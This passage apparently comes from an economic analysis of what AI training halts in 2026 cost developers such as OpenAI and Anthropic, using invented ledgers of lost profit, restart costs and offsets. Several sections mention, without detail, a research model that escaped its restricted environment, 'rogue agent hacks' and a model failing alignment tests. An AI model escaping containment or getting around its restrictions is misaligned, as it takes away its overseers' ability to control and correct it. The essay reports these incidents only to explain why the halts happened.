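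The value of safety research also depends on which rule governments adopt. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on the compute used for AI research but prefers to block training until safeguards catch up, because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Under that rule, a developer could end a halt sooner by doing better safety research. A fixed limit on research compute would not be lifted sooner because of such research, and safety teams would compete with other researchers for the permitted chips unless the rule exempted them.

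Lifland, unlike Amodei, prefers compute limits. These have a clear advantage if nobody can yet judge reliably whether a powerful model is safe, because they don't depend on that judgment. A company that can resume training by presenting good evidence of safety has a financial reason to make the evidence look convincing, and regulators might not be able to tell when the evidence was wrong.

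## The net loss after offsets

A developer that wants to know what a halt cost has to compare it with the same months without one:

net loss = profit lost because the next model comes late + restart costs − offsets

The lost profit comes from customers who would have paid for the new model earlier and from those who left for a rival in the meantime. Subtracting the departed customers from continuing income as well would count their loss twice.

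Restart costs are the extra spending needed to resume training. In September, OpenAI had to repair the gap that had let a research model out of its restricted environment, then test the repair by attacking the system, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). KSL reports that when training resumed, OpenAI barred its frontier models from the internet during training. That restriction may make some training slower or less useful, but it isn't a restart cost because a developer could adopt it without halting.

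A restart can also be gradual. After OpenAI's two-week pause in August, its alignment lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to the news site Forkast. If a developer's training returns to full speed at a steady rate over four weeks, the developer loses as much training as it would if the halt lasted two more weeks.

### An invented ledger

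The figures in this ledger are invented, for a developer roughly the size of Anthropic. The weekly loss from the delayed model starts at $300 million in week 0, just before the halt, and rises by $20 million each week as rivals release new models. It reaches $320 million in the first week of the halt and $420 million in the sixth. Restarting costs $100 million. Each week, the developer earns $60 million from reused compute, as in the earlier worked example, and $50 million from product work finished sooner.

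For a halt of n weeks, in millions of dollars:

lost profit = 300n + 10n(n + 1)

offsets = 110n

| Length of halt | Lost profit | Restart costs | Offsets | Net loss | Share of cost covered by offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | $2.22 billion | $0.10 billion | $0.66 billion | $1.66 billion | 28% |
| 26 weeks | $14.82 billion | $0.10 billion | $2.86 billion | $12.06 billion | 19% |
| 78 weeks | $85.02 billion | $0.10 billion | $8.58 billion | $76.54 billion | 10% |

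The offsets cover a smaller share of the cost of a long halt because they bring in the same $110 million each week, while each week of the halt costs more than the one before. The 78-week halt is 13 times as long as the six-week halt, but its net loss is 46 times as large.

The last row probably overstates the loss. By week 78, the developer is losing $1.86 billion a week, which is more than Anthropic's weekly revenue in October. The developer can't lose more profit than it would have made by continuing to train, though it might have grown enough by then to make such a loss possible. If the loss stopped rising at $1 billion a week, which it reaches in week 35, offsets would cover 13% of the cost at 78 weeks instead of 10%.

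The $50 million a week from product work is a generous estimate for a short halt. In the earlier example, finishing a feature four weeks early gained Anthropic about $125 million in total, and most of the ways to speed up sales to individual companies earned far less. If product work earns $125 million over six weeks instead of the ledger's $300 million, offsets cover 21% of the cost, and if it earns nothing, they cover 16%.

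### Bills that the developer would pay anyway

The net loss excludes rent on idle machines, such as the $86 million a week in the earlier example, because the developer would have paid that rent without the halt too. The only difference is that the model arrives later. Adding six weeks of rent would overstate the net loss by 31%, raising it from $1.66 billion to about $2.18 billion.

The error is easy to make because of how accountants calculate profit. They might subtract the $86 million rent from what the model would have earned in the first week and report a lost profit of $234 million. Adding the rent back to that figure would correctly give $320 million. But the ledger's $320 million is already the figure before rent, so adding the rent to it counts the rent twice.

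The staff Anthropic is moving to safety work include several senior leaders from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic would pay these people with or without the halt, so it loses only the work they would have done in their old jobs. If they stay in their new jobs after January, that loss will continue after the halt has ended.

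Rent is an extra cost only if the halt makes the developer rent more than it otherwise would. For instance, a lease might expire before the delayed run finishes, forcing the developer to find replacement machines at short notice. The developer might also rent extra machines to catch up. If it spends $200 million to recover the sixth week of the delay, it avoids a loss of $420 million, a net saving of $220 million. The ledger should then include the $200 million and leave out the $420 million.

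The developer may count saved rent as an offset if it can return a machine and stop paying for it, but it can't also count income from using that machine.

### The inputs that matter most

The next table doubles one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input doubled | Net loss, 6 weeks | Net loss, 26 weeks | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.66 billion | $12.06 billion | |
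| Starting loss, to $600 million a week | $3.46 billion | $19.86 billion | Growth in Anthropic's total revenue |
| Weekly rise, to $40 million | $2.08 billion | $19.08 billion | Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter |
| Restart costs, to $200 million | $1.76 billion | $12.16 billion | OpenAI's descriptions of the work, without a price |
| Reused compute, to $120 million a week | $1.30 billion | $10.50 billion | Anthropic's compute spending and market rents |
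| Product work, to $100 million a week | $1.36 billion | $10.76 billion | Spending by Anthropic's large customers |

The starting loss matters most in a short halt, but the weekly rise matters as much at 29 weeks and more after that. Outsiders know least about these two inputs. Anthropic's published accounts don't give the profit it expects from an unreleased model or how quickly that profit would shrink as rivals released theirs. The evidence on reused compute is better, but doubling that offset reduces the net loss at six weeks by only about a fifth.

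The one-time restart payment of $100 million has little effect on the lost profit, but a slow restart can add much more. If training takes four weeks to return to full speed, the extra two weeks of delay add $900 million to the loss in a six-week halt.

### When rivals halt too

If every rival stops at the same time, nobody releases a better model and the loss stays at $300 million a week. Offsets then cover 35% of the cost at six weeks, 36% at 26 weeks and 37% at 78 weeks. The net loss at 26 weeks is $5.04 billion instead of $12.06 billion.

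In an earlier example, a joint halt left so many chips idle that the value of reused compute fell by half, to $30 million a week. Offsets would then cover only 25% of the cost at six weeks, a smaller share than if the developer halted alone. But the developer's net loss would also be smaller, at $1.42 billion instead of $1.66 billion, so the share covered is a poor guide to which halt a developer should prefer.

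OpenAI and Anthropic may have come close to a joint halt in the summer of 2026 without arranging one. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing down, while Anthropic held that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios thought this could put the companies on different release schedules. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The pauses probably overlapped, in which case OpenAI lost less ground than it appeared to.

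Deliberately coordinating a halt is harder. Siddiqui reports that Altman talked at a staff meeting in September about a voluntary pause alongside rival developers, but the companies might not agree on one. According to TechSpot, Altman's public support for Amodei's call to slow down also helped provoke an antitrust lawsuit. Legal fees and damages from such a case would add to the cost of a joint halt.

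The companies have since proposed rules that each could follow separately. In the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Earlier that month, Pachocki had suggested "common limits" on model development, which each developer would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. One possible measure for such limits is a newly pretrained model's error in predicting text. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and weighed the measure's strengths and weaknesses.

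The leading developer would reach a limit of this kind first, so it would have to stop first. If its rivals are 13 weeks behind, they keep releasing better models until they reach the limit too, so the leader's weekly loss rises for 13 weeks, to $560 million, and then stays there. Offsets cover 22% of the cost at 26 weeks and 20% at 78 weeks, which falls between the results for halting alone and for halting together. The leader could also reduce the loss through post-training, since the measure, as Kaplan points out, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

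### Halts of different scope

The basic ledger treats every week of halt as a week of delay. That is roughly right when all training stops, but a developer that postpones only pretraining can make up some of the time through research. The next table compares three six-week halts, using these invented assumptions:

- **Pretraining only.** Research recovers two of the six weeks. Offsets and restart costs stay as in the basic ledger.
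- **All training.** The next model is six weeks late. Existing models also stop improving, which costs another $100 million a week. The developer has more idle machines and earns $100 million a week from them.
- **All training and tool use.** Engineers can no longer run agents to test their products, so product work earns only $10 million a week. Securing the systems raises restart costs to $300 million.

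| | Pretraining only | All training | All training and tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | $1.40 billion | $2.82 billion | $2.82 billion |
| Restart costs | $0.10 billion | $0.10 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Offsets | $0.66 billion | $0.90 billion | $0.66 billion |
| Net loss | $0.84 billion | $2.02 billion | $2.46 billion |
| Share of cost covered | 44% | 31% | 21% |

Stopping all training frees more machines, but it also prevents the improvements that would have kept existing customers. Stopping tool use as well makes the freed staff less productive when the developer needs them to find other income. OpenAI's September halt was closest in scope to the last column, though it affected only the most capable models and lasted about six days.

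The result of halting pretraining alone depends heavily on how much time research recovers. If the next product were three days late, which is the upper end of Lifland's estimate of the delay to dangerous capabilities, the developer in the ledger would lose $137 million in profit, pay $100 million to restart and receive $660 million in offsets. Halting would leave it about $420 million better off. It would break even if the delay were about 12 days.

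A profit that large is hard to believe. If the developer could earn more by using its machines to serve customers than to train, it would presumably be doing so already. So either the offsets in the ledger are too high for such a halt, or the halt delays the product by more than three days. The second is quite possible, because Lifland's estimate is for the pace of research as a whole. Anthropic could learn nearly as much by the spring as it would have without the halt and still launch its next large model several weeks late.

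### Starting a run again

In September, OpenAI interrupted the training of a model that had escaped its restrictions. TechSpot reports that OpenAI will not resume that run and plans to start a new one with additional alignment improvements. A developer that discards a run loses the time it has already spent on it as well as the time it spends halted.

Suppose a one-week halt begins five weeks into a training run. The model will be one week late if the developer resumes the run where it stopped, or six weeks late if it restarts from the beginning.

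| | Continue the run | Start again |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | $320 million | $2,220 million |
| Restart costs | $100 million | $100 million |
| Offsets | $110 million | $110 million |
| Net loss | $310 million | $2,210 million |
| Share of cost covered | 26% | 5% |

Starting again costs as much as a six-week halt but brings only one week of offsets, because the chips and staff spend the other five weeks repeating discarded training. The net loss is therefore larger than the $1.66 billion for an ordinary six-week halt. The ledger leaves out the rent for the five discarded weeks because the cost of the delay already includes it.

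OpenAI's actual loss may have been much smaller. The escaped model was an internal research model that OpenAI may never have planned to sell. OpenAI's engineers can reuse their training tasks and code. They may also be able to reuse a copy of the model from before the trouble began, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview. If the abandoned run would have produced a model that failed its alignment tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, stopping early may have saved time.

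The halt also may not have caused this loss. OpenAI had reason to discard a model that got around its restrictions even if other training had continued. The repeated weeks should count as a loss from the halt only if the developer would otherwise have finished the run and used the result.

### What the halts of 2026 may have cost

The companies have described the cost mostly in words rather than figures. OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter standards had been very costly and had delayed its frontier research. Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei calls Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" because American developers have such narrow leads over one another. He adds that Chinese models usually trail by no more than six to 12 months.

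The dollar value of this position in the race depends on where the developer starts. A company with a three-month lead that loses six weeks is still ahead, so it might lose only the customers who have to wait. At a constant loss of $300 million a week, its net loss over six weeks would be $1.24 billion. A company that starts level with its rivals may fall behind at once. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks OpenAI's safety problems slowed it by about as much this autumn. If so, Anthropic may lose little ground to its main rival, though it will earn money from its next model later than planned.

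Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check on the size of its loss. Its average revenue rose from about $892 million a week in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.31 billion in the third, so weekly revenue grew by about $32 million each week. If all of that growth depended on new models, and the next ones came six weeks late, Anthropic would earn about $190 million a week less, or $10 billion over a year. If only a quarter of the growth depended on new models and the gap closed after six months, the loss would be about $1.25 billion.

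Both figures are revenue, so lost profit would be lower by the cost of serving customers. The six-week ledger's estimate of $2.22 billion in lost profit falls within this range, but the range is too wide to test that estimate well. It also assumes that Anthropic's research recovers none of the six weeks.

Investors appeared to think the delay cost Anthropic nothing or even helped it. Its shares rose about 7% at the market open after Amodei's announcement (Nolan) and closed 15.9% higher at $106.45 (ABC News). The company's market value grew by $190 billion that day, to $1.42 trillion, according to a South Korean news article (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*).

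But a share price is far too noisy to measure this loss. If investors had known that the delay would cost exactly $1.66 billion, and nothing else had happened, the price should have fallen by about 12 cents, but it rose by $14.57. Some investors may have trusted the company more because of its caution. Others may have been looking for a bargain, since the shares had dipped below their initial price the week before. Other technology shares also rose, including Alphabet, which gained 7.4%. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and that news may have impressed investors more than the delay worried them.

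Anthropic's next results may be just as misleading. In the six-week ledger, the developer receives $660 million in offsets during the halt and spends $100 million on restarting, so its accounts for that quarter look $560 million better. The $2.22 billion in lost profit comes later, when the model should have been on sale. Anthropic probably gained less than the developer in the ledger, because it moved staff to safety work rather than products. Still, good results for the end of 2026 would be weak evidence of what the delay cost, because its effect on sales should begin in 2027.

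The cost of OpenAI's halts is hard to estimate for a different reason. The company stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time, and Altman expected the August pause to affect later releases. To estimate the cost, outsiders would need the original and actual release dates of those models, OpenAI's sales forecasts from before the halt, and the date its largest reinforcement learning run resumed.

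### Cash reserves

A developer's cash reserves determine whether it can survive the net loss, but do not reduce the loss. In the ledger, a six-week halt causes a net loss of $1.66 billion, so a developer with only $1 billion in the bank might run out of money when the lost sales reduced its income. It would then have to borrow on bad terms, sell shares at a low price or restart training before its safeguards were ready.

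Anthropic has far more than that. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising $65 billion in May, according to Tully. It raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November, ABC News reports. Together with the cash, investments and available credit it had at the end of September, the November proceeds come to about $228 billion. The 26-week net loss in the ledger is about 5% of that total, and the 78-week loss is about a third.

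A harsher test is to assume that Anthropic's revenue halves, from $81 billion a year at October's rate to about $40 billion. It owes roughly $70 billion for computing and other commitments in the year after September, and its other expenses would be about $23 billion a year if they stayed at the third quarter's level, excluding the donation charge. Its shortfall would be a little over $50 billion a year, which its reserves could cover for about four years if its costs didn't grow. Tully expects Anthropic's spending on compute to grow a great deal, which would shorten that time.

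Amodei has tried to limit this danger by ordering less computing capacity than the most optimistic forecasts would justify. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that he accepted the risk of not meeting all the demand for AI and criticised unnamed rivals for "YOLOing", or spending recklessly. A halted developer with smaller commitments has lower bills to pay from its reserves. If customers are already waiting for capacity, it can also more easily find paying work for the machines it no longer uses for training.

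OpenAI has less room to absorb a loss because it already loses about $5 billion every six weeks. Another $1.66 billion in losses would increase what it needs from investors over six weeks by a third, though much of the extra need would come months after the halt. Investors who doubted that the next model would make up for the delay could demand a larger share of the company, a cost to existing shareholders that the ledger doesn't include.
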